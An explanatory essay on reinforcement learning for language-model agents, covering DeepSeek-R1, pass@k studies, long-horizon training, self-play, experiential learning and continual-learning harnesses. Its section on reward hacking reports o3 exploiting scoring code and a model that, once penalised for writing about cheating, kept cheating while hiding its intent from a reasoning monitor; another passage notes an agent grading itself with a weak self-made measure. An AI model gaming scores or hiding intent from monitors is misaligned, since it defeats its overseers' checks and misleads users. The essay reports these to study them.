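DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much the method could achieve on short tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that went from text prediction to reinforcement learning without training on worked examples in between. At each training step, the model tried 32 questions 16 times each. Simple rules scored the attempts by checking whether a mathematical answer matched the known one or a program passed its tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but no rule scored the reasoning itself.

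R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although training did not directly reward any of this.

The starting model had already had some exposure to such reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and was hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and rewards for readable and helpful answers, and the AIME score rose slightly to 79.8%.

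R1 improved much less on software engineering. Testing a change to a large program takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The large gains came on problems where a model could make millions of attempts and have each one checked immediately. Developers used similar training for the reasoning models that did much better than their predecessors on formal planning tests.

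### New ability or better odds

A higher score after training doesn't necessarily mean a model can solve new problems. In an invented example, a test has two problems, and the model may try each one once or 128 times.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Solved in one attempt, on average | Solved within 128 attempts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
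| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve problem B. The share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts is called *pass@k*.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the researchers read a sample of the solutions. Of 25 very hard questions that the base model had answered correctly at least once, it had reasoned soundly at least once on 24.

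They concluded that reinforcement learning made existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did add some. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

NVIDIA objected that the training had been too short. Its ProRL project trained models for many more steps, which extended the range of problems they could solve, although progress eventually stalled. A successor, BroRL, got past this plateau by having the model make many more attempts at each problem. The model learns from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail, and the extra attempts raised the share of such problems from 41% to 62%.

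Experiments with artificial skills help explain the disagreement. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned functions such as f and g separately, without seeing f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the functions. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that already had the component skills gained abilities that their earlier versions didn't show even in hundreds of attempts. Models that had instead memorised finished combinations only became more reliable, and their earlier versions matched them within 32 attempts.

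*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit, using chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. After reinforcement learning, a model could solve chains of three to five problems if it had already been trained on chains of two. If it had been trained only on single problems, it didn't improve at all. This conflicts with Yuan's result, and the difference may depend on how close the first model already was to combining skills by chance.

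*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested models on combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange them in new ways. They remained weak at expressions nested deeply to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). To write one of these from left to right, a model has to commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest. This may be why the models struggled, as on the path-star graph.

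A model needs some successes to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training. In each round, they found the problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The improvement can't be credited to learning from outcomes alone, because the teacher supplied the first successes.

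A result by Qin and colleagues, also described in *Primitives and Paths*, is more worrying for planning. They separated mathematical problem-solving into planning, execution and checking, and found that reinforcement learning mainly made execution more dependable. Weak planning remained the obstacle on unfamiliar problems. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that work by typing commands. Of 60 basic skills, those that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, and the training seems to have changed how the agents chose and combined skills.

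But on long tasks, better odds at each step can amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even with 256 tries. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along similar lines that improving steps a model can already manage can let it produce long solutions that it would practically never have produced before. The tests on which base models caught up consist mostly of short problems, so they provide little evidence about this effect.

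### Finding the steps that mattered

Rewarding progress during an attempt can improve credit assignment. In a version of GRPO that scores each step of the reasoning, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow it, so tokens in the same attempt no longer all get the same advantage from a single final score. But this method needs a way to measure progress, and DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for intermediate steps because language models had found ways to exploit them.

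Another way is to bring back the value function, which can estimate after each action whether the prospects of success have improved. Guo and colleagues consider this inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end, since the network has to predict the result from a half-finished text. ArCHer, a 2024 method, makes this easier by estimating values for whole turns instead of tokens. If an agent takes 50 turns of 200 tokens each, the value function has to carry information across 50 steps instead of 10,000. A second learning process uses those estimates to train the tokens within each turn. Its developers reported that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much practice as earlier methods, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

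Training over many turns can also break down. RAGEN (2025) trained small models on simple games, including Sokoban, and found a recurring collapse that it called the *echo trap*. The model began to repeat the same phrases and actions, so the attempts in a group became similar and earned nearly the same reward. GRPO then had little to compare, and the updates became erratic. Keeping only the tasks on which results varied most made training more stable. RAGEN's agents also tended to stop reasoning usefully when the reward depended only on the final result.

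In *SEED*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extract more information from each finished attempt. The model reads the whole record and writes a short lesson, such as a routine that worked or a mistake to avoid. It then calculates the probability of each token it wrote during the attempt, with and without the lesson in its context. If the lesson makes an action more likely, training reinforces that action more strongly.

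Suppose an agent looking for a candle went to the second shelf, an action it had given a probability of 0.2. If the lesson raises that probability to 0.5, the action gets a weight of 0.71 in the method's simplest setting. If the lesson lowers it to 0.05, the weight is 0.2. This extra term never discourages an action outright, so the method still relies on ordinary GRPO, which runs alongside it, to do that. Once trained, the model no longer needs the lessons.

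On ALFWorld's household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 75.0% of the time with GRPO and 91.8% with SEED. The study seems to have averaged these two figures differently. Weighting the six kinds of task equally, as it did for SEED, would lower GRPO's figure to 70.7% and make the improvement larger. On tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, the success rate was 70.9% with GRPO and 86.2% with SEED.

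Some of this gain came from a larger model, GLM-5.2, which wrote the examples that taught the small model how to draw lessons. The small model reached 87.0% without the token-by-token comparison and 86.0% without the examples, so either half of the method was enough for most of the improvement.

### Attempts that take hours

The tasks in ALFWorld take a few dozen turns. Alibaba's QwenGyre applies reinforcement learning to far longer tasks, such as building a whole software project from a written description. One attempt can last hours, involve hundreds of exchanges with the computer and process nearly a million tokens (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, *QwenGyre*, 2026).

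GRPO can't calculate any advantage until all 16 attempts in a group have scores, so if one attempt takes four hours and the rest take two, expensive processors sit idle. QwenGyre moves processors from running attempts to training as attempts finish, and moves them back when new attempts start.

The record of an attempt also now splits into branches, because the harness summarises old history and hands parts of the work to assistant agents. QwenGyre trains on at most five branches per attempt and counts any text they share only once. It also averages within each attempt, so that attempts with many branches don't count for more.

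When time runs out, QwenGyre scores whatever the agent has finished. This addresses the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, because 16 unfinished projects with different amounts of working code get different scores. If a fault in the testing software leaves a score missing, it doesn't count as zero, because the fault isn't evidence of how well the agent did.

Qwen 3.8, Alibaba's flagship model, improved from 52.5% to 58.5% on a project-building test over 48 training steps. Training took 75 hours with QwenGyre, compared with 135 and 91 hours for two more conventional ways of sharing the processors. All three methods reached similar scores during training, so QwenGyre made training faster but didn't help the model learn more from each attempt.

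This practice takes a lot of time. The smaller model in the study made 24,576 attempts over 48 training steps, and each attempt lasted 1.93 hours on average. One copy of the model working without a break would have needed more than five years to make them all, whereas AlphaGo Zero played 200 times as many games in three days.

### Copying long attempts

Imitation needs far less computing, provided a stronger model can supply the attempts. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, built a collection called TerminalHorizon for this purpose. They first had an independent agent try each task to check whether it required the intended work. One task was meant to involve writing an important function, but the materials already contained it, so the agent only had to change one number. The researchers rebuilt such tasks, then added requirements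 that depended on earlier results.

Zou and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 2,852 of a DeepSeek model's attempts at the tasks. These attempts averaged 52.8 turns, compared with 4 to 16 in other collections. Qwen3.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. Another team had reached 52.8% from the same starting model with 32,000 attempts. The tasks in the two collections also differ, so the length of the attempts may not fully explain the better result.

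Many of the copied attempts must have failed. The DeepSeek model solved half of a sample of 100 tasks, yet the researchers kept 93% of its attempts. If the sample was typical, nearly half of the collected attempts failed. Failed attempts can still show how to investigate a problem or respond to an error.

Training on more of a teacher's attempt isn't always better. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied how much of each attempt a model learned from. Models trained only on the beginnings gave up too early, while those trained on the longest stretches kept going when they should have stopped. Training on 12,000 tokens of each attempt worked better than 16,000. The best method trained on short beginnings first, then added only the continuations to which the model already gave the highest probability. This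 raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126.

In *AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026), the teacher spends each attempt trying to improve one solution over many rounds. The solution is either a machine-learning system or a program for a difficult problem. *AREX-2* kept attempts with high final scores, even if some rounds had made the solution worse. The model read the failed rounds but was trained to predict only the steps that led to progress, so it learned how to continue after a mistake without learning to make the mistake. This partly addresses the old weakness of behaviour cloning, although the mistakes are the teacher's and may differ from the learner's own.

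On a set of machine-learning competitions, the trained model won a medal 81.8% of the time. The untrained model won one 68.2% of the time with the same written guidance and number of rounds, and 28.8% of the time without the guidance and extra rounds, so these made a bigger difference than the training did.

AREX-2 also did well at answering hard questions by searching the web, although the new attempts included no such tasks. Its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 84.0% as its average number of turns increased from 47 to 143, without being told whether its answers were right. Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that persistence and self-correction transfer between fields. AREX-2 beat an earlier AREX model by more than 12 points at a similar number of turns, but the two started from different base models. A fairer test would train the same base model with and without the new attempts.

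### Simple games as practice for reasoning

Self-play trains a language model on games against copies of itself, without a teacher or a set of problems with known answers. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a model this way on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card game that rewards bluffing, then tested it on mathematics and general reasoning.

The two players in such games start with unequal chances, so SPIRAL compares each result with the average for that player's role. Without this correction, training became unstable and the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning. After playing only Kuhn poker, Qwen3-4B-Base scored about 8.6 percentage points higher on mathematics and 8.4 on general reasoning, which was a bigger improvement than it got from imitating 25,000 games by an expert player.

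The researchers attribute this to habits useful in both settings, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. That is plausible for poker, but the starting model had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and almost any practice at reasoning before answering might have helped it. A model that already had reasoning training gained only about 2 points on average. Scores on mathematics tests also don't show whether the games taught the model to plan over longer horizons.

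### Raising the score without doing the job

A reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a delivery agent earns a point whenever the database lists a parcel as delivered, it can earn the point by editing the database without delivering the parcel. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. GRPO counts such an attempt as a success, and on a hard task it may be the only success in the group. If one attempt cheats and the other seven fail without cheating, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, which is more than each successful attempt would get if two of the eight had succeeded honestly.

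In 2025, METR measured how often this happened with OpenAI's o3. In a set of AI research tasks, the model exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs. When one task asked it to make a program faster, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned that instead of computing it. On a broader set of tasks, the model exploited the scoring in only 8 of 1,087 runs. One likely reason for the difference is that it could read the scoring code in the research tasks. METR tested the finished model, so the figures don't prove that reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, though such training would reinforce this behaviour.

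Developers can reduce reward hacking by scoring answers with fixed rules instead of a learned judge, as DeepSeek did for mathematics and code. DeepSeek also trained R1 on a model's judgement of helpfulness, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on that judgement led to reward hacking. Fixed rules would be most useful for tasks such as writing an essay or a business plan, but no simple rule can score these.

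Another precaution is to hide the scoring. The AREX-2 researchers kept their test data out of the agent's reach and discarded attempts that tried to reconstruct the answers. Hidden scoring can also expose unintentional mistakes. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen model had 12 hours to combine several views of a scene into a three-dimensional model. It created its own measure of success, which compared the result with only one view and so missed surfaces visible from the others. It scored well on this measure and stopped after 12 minutes. The TerminalHorizon model kept checking its work against other views, and its hidden score was 27% higher.

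Developers can also use a second model to check the first model's reasoning for signs of cheating. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that this caught far more cheating than monitoring actions alone, because the model often wrote down what it intended to do. When they penalised the model for such thoughts during training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

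## Proposals to learn mainly from experience

The weights of a language model usually stop changing once its developer releases it. Some researchers want systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions and to keep learning for as long as they run.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case for learning mainly from experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning. They argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, and that developers will soon run out of human data good enough to improve a strong model. They also write that progress from human data alone is slowing. Others dispute this. Raschka, for example, states in the title of an article that pre-training has not reached a plateau.

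### Streams, rewards and predictions

Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a *stream* of experience lasting months or years, instead of a series of separate conversations. Their example is a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices. It could track sleep and exercise over many months and adjust its advice based on what worked. Some of its steps might bring no benefit at first, or even make things slightly worse, but help later.

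The rewards would be *grounded*, meaning that they measure the effects of an action. Developers often train language models on a person's opinion of an answer, given before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert might approve of a cake recipe after reading it, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake and reported how it tasted. If the expert underrates an unusual recipe, a model trained on the expert's opinion won't learn to suggest it.

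The agent would plan using a world model that predicts the effects of the agent's actions. For example, before recommending a gym or a health podcast, an assistant would predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and it would correct the model when the prediction was wrong. Silver and Sutton doubt that reasoning learned from people is enough, because it inherits their mistakes. A model trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, but physicists needed experiments to get beyond them.

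Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by trying problems and testing the results with a proof checker.

### Can a text predictor be surprised?

Sutton goes further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that predicting the next word is not a goal in any useful sense because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He also argues that a model that predicts what a person would say does not predict what will happen, so events cannot prove it wrong and it cannot learn from them.

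This claim is mostly right about training on text, where the loss measures surprise only at what somebody wrote, but it is too strong for current agents. An agent using the Schema harness in ARC-AGI-3 revises its theory of the game when a prediction fails, so it can be surprised by an outcome, even if the surprise doesn't change its weights.

Reasoning models also pose a difficulty for Sutton's argument, since their training already rewards results. Sutton answered in the interview that solving a mathematical problem means working out the consequences of given assumptions, which is quite different from finding out how the world behaves. That distinction holds for DeepSeek-R1's mathematics, but it is harder to apply to an agent trained on software projects, which has to run programs to find out what they do.

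Patel's other objection was that human text gives a learner a good place to start, and AlphaProof's training supports this objection. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on the system, reports that the main training phase started from a model already trained on examples. That phase used as much computing as a single specialised chip would do in about 80,000 days. The paper also reports that, after learning from this experience, the program solved far more problems and needed much less search to solve them.

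People rely on earlier knowledge too. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, children and adults played Crafter, an unfamiliar survival game, for up to 20 minutes. The adults took a little over 2,700 actions on average and the children over 1,300. The reinforcement learning agents, which started from scratch, were each allowed a million steps, about 370 times as many as the average adult took. The study doesn't establish how few they needed, but the researchers point out that the people had a lifetime of experience to draw on.

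A good starting model matters most when success is rare. A network with random weights that tries to write a working program will fail every time, so a method such as GRPO has no successful attempts to compare with the failed ones. AlphaGo Zero could begin from random play because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both play, but few other tasks guarantee a success.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

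Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google Cloud will supply the company's computing.

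In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to new science through its own actions, without any training on human data. This aim is more radical than that of Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay, which proposed combining learning from experience with the breadth that language models get from text.

Huang and Lin work for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding round, and their announcement contains no experiments with the new system. They cite Silver's earlier work as evidence. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated at about 3,700 Elo points and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000, a rise they credit to self-play and the removal of human games from training. Much of that rise came from a better network. AlphaGo Master had the newer type of network but started from human games, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 to 11,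 which corresponds to a gap of only about 360 points. A superlearner would also need somebody to build its world and choose its reward, whereas the rules of Go supplied both.

Sutton founded his own company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Sutton and Javed want to build an agent that keeps learning while it works. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say their target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. A single graphics processor in a data centre can use several hundred watts.

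These are also aims, and the most relevant result predates the company. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained networks on long series of tasks and found that the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. A method called *continual backpropagation* prevented this by constantly resetting a few of the network's least useful units.

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a different fault, in which training on a new task overwrites what the network knew about an old one. On the podcast, Sutton says that the ideas behind this method make forgetting "totally curable". The 2024 result doesn't establish that, because a network could stay quick to learn and still forget.

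The two companies also seem to disagree about simulation. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Sutton and Javed say the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator and call synthetic data a big mistake.

### Discovering the learning rule

People worked out learning rules such as temporal-difference learning and policy gradients by hand. If a program learns better from experience than from people, it might also use experience to find better learning rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a program could discover alternatives to ideas as basic as the value function.

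Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* on DiscoRL, a learning rule that a program found. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an equation determines how the agent changes after each experience. DiscoRL replaces the equation with a second neural network, the *meta-network*, which receives the agent's predictions and rewards and sets the targets for the agent's next update. The agent also makes extra predictions with no fixed meaning, so that the search for a learning rule can find a use for them.

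The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is useless for training agents. Hundreds of agents learn in separate environments, all using the same meta-network. The program measures how well they do, calculates what small change to the meta-network would have improved their results, and makes that change. After many repetitions, the agents learn quickly, and the finished meta-network can train a new agent in an environment that wasn't used to develop it.

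The researchers found one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They found a second, Disco103, using 103 environments, made up of the Atari games and two other collections. They tested both rules on Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and Sokoban, none of which they had used to find the rules. Across their benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best existing ones or came close, and more varied training environments produced a stronger rule. Some of the extra predictions turned out to forecast large rewards.

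This is the best-supported published result in this line of work, and Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable. It shows that experience can improve how an agent learns as well as what it learns. But every environment was a game with a built-in score that agents could play as often as they liked. A learning rule discovered in such games may be poorly suited to a business that gets one result a month. It is also unclear whether a meta-network is the best way to search for rules, because Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the alternatives.

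### Keeping lessons outside the weights

An agent can also learn from experience without training, if its harness keeps what it has learned. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) divides what a harness can keep into memory, skills and protocols. For the delivery van, a memory might be a record that the bridge was closed on 9 of the last 30 mornings. A skill might be a small program that places the call and picks the route, and a protocol might be the instruction to phone before leaving.

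In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pokémon games, which take many hours and thousands of button presses. The agent started with little more than the screen, a text map and the buttons. At regular intervals, the same model reread the recent part of the game, looked for failures such as walking in circles, and rewrote the agent's instructions, notes, skills and assistant agents. The game then continued from the same point.

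With the self-revising harness, the median Gemini 3.1 Pro run on Pokémon Emerald reached every milestone and cost $130. Without the revisions, it reached 98% of them and cost $215. Self-revision helps only if the model is good enough to write useful notes and follow them. The weakest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% of the milestones with the plain harness but only 3% to 13% with the self-revising one.

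Most of this is learning within one game. A new run of Pokémon Red that began with the notes and skills from an earlier run was also more efficient, but it was still the same game.

*PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes PILOT, a system from the AllSpark Team that covers many different tasks. A supervisor watches a worker, can redirect or stop it, and writes down skills and lessons as the work goes on. Both roles use the same model with fixed weights. In one run, the worker had spent over 20 minutes adjusting a program for Core War, a game in which small programs fight, and kept getting draws. The supervisor told it to drop the approach and start from a published program, and the worker then met every target.

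The researchers tested learning over time by running the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 repeatedly, carrying the skills and notes from each pass into the next.

| Tasks solved | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test, no lessons carried over | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| First sweep of the series | 66.3% | 68.5% |
| Best sweep of the series | 80.9% | 80.9% |

The reported gains of 14.6 and 12.4 points compare the last two rows. Measured against the separate test, the gains are 9.0 and 9.6 points. Picking the best of about 20 sweeps also raises the scores, since some sweeps will do well by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because a simpler harness called Pi gained only 2.3 points by the same measure, and PILOT's agents were writing a little over half as many tokens per task by the end.

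It is less certain what the agents had learned. Every sweep contained the same 89 tasks, so a saved skill could help by recording how to solve one of them. Although the agents never saw their scores, the researchers kept only the lessons from runs that a checking program had marked as successful. An agent in ordinary work would often have no such program. The experiment supports using notes for recurring work, but it doesn't show how much they help with a new task.

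There is some evidence that lessons transfer. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks that were not used to develop its harness. The complete harness raised the model's score by 0.092, and removing the file of lessons reduced that gain by 0.076. The lessons helped only in combination with a ledger that the harness also kept. By contrast, *Continual-ARC* found that most harnesses, used as supplied, did not learn measurably from a stream of puzzles. Simple expert advice on what to write down greatly improved their memory for puzzles they had seen, but solving new ones required changing the model's weights. DAgger, the method that collects an expert's corrections, achieved this with a short stream of tasks.

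Notes can replace training when the lesson is short enough to state. A single sentence about a dishonest client could prevent the next bad contract, whereas reinforcement learning might need hundreds of bad contracts to teach the same lesson. A person can also read the sentence and delete it if it is wrong. But notes can't easily hold a skill that nobody can put into words, such as AlphaGo Zero's judgement of a position, and they take up space in the context. They also work only if the model recognises when an old lesson applies.

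### Forgetting and outdated lessons

Continual learning has to preserve old abilities while adding new ones. When a model learns by updating its weights, one precaution is to store earlier attempts and mix them into later training. This takes more computing power as the store grows, and a company may not be allowed to keep its customers' records.

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) points out that an agent whose weights stay fixed can still lose an ability when someone changes its notes or skills, just as training can make a model lose one. An instruction to answer customers briefly might improve most replies but ruin the ones that need a full explanation. *Self-Harness* (2026) guards against this by having the model propose small changes to its own harness and keeping only those that improve the agent without making it unacceptably worse elsewhere.

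Lessons can also be wrong, or stop being true. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), AI agents working on a biology problem kept a numbered file of lessons, which grew from 40 items on day 5 to 62 by day 30. Two were corrected after official results contradicted them. Another idea lowered the official score on day 2 but proved useful much later in a different form, so a note saying only that it didn't work would have been too broad. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by revising the lessons the agent used after each task, based on what happened. It did better than methods that only add new notes.

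### Slow, costly and dangerous experience

Telling a 52% chance of success from a 50% one takes about 9,800 trials per option, which would last more than 800 years if each result took a month, as it might in a shop. A thousand shops run by copies of one agent could test both options in under two years, but the shops would have different customers and the market would change in the meantime. A value function can shorten the wait by learning from early signs such as weekly sales, provided those signs predict the final result. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience is slow, citing drug trials, and count this as a possible safety benefit because it may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

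Simulators provide faster practice, but an agent learns only what the simulator contains. Claude Fable 5.2 made a profit in Vending-Bench 2, where a formula generates the customers. It lost money in real businesses because it had to find customers itself, and more practice with the simulated vending machine would not have taught it to do that. A team could add advertising to the simulator, but the team would need to know how real people respond to adverts, which is part of what the agent was supposed to discover.

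Learning by trial and error also means making mistakes. A bad experiment in Go loses at most a game, but a health assistant can't try random doses. Rare disasters are especially hard to learn about this way, because an agent would have to take an action about 3,000 times without an accident to be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once in a thousand times. Medical books and accident reports already warn of many such dangers, so an agent can learn about them without anyone else being hurt. Avoiding that harm seems to me a stronger reason to keep human data than saving computation.

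### Who chooses the reward

Grounded rewards are plentiful, as Silver and Sutton say, listing examples such as profit, exam results and energy use. None of these is exactly what a person wants, so reward hacking remains possible. For example, a lower resting heart rate usually means better fitness, but certain drugs lower it without improving fitness.

They propose letting the user guide the choice of reward. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward by combining heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user later said they were unhappy with the results, the system would adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a lot of independent learning.

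This would correct mistakes that the user notices and can still undo. It would be less effective against slow harm, or against an agent that learns to keep the user satisfied without improving their health, because satisfaction can also be raised in the wrong way. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment with what people want is not guaranteed. They also warn that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand.
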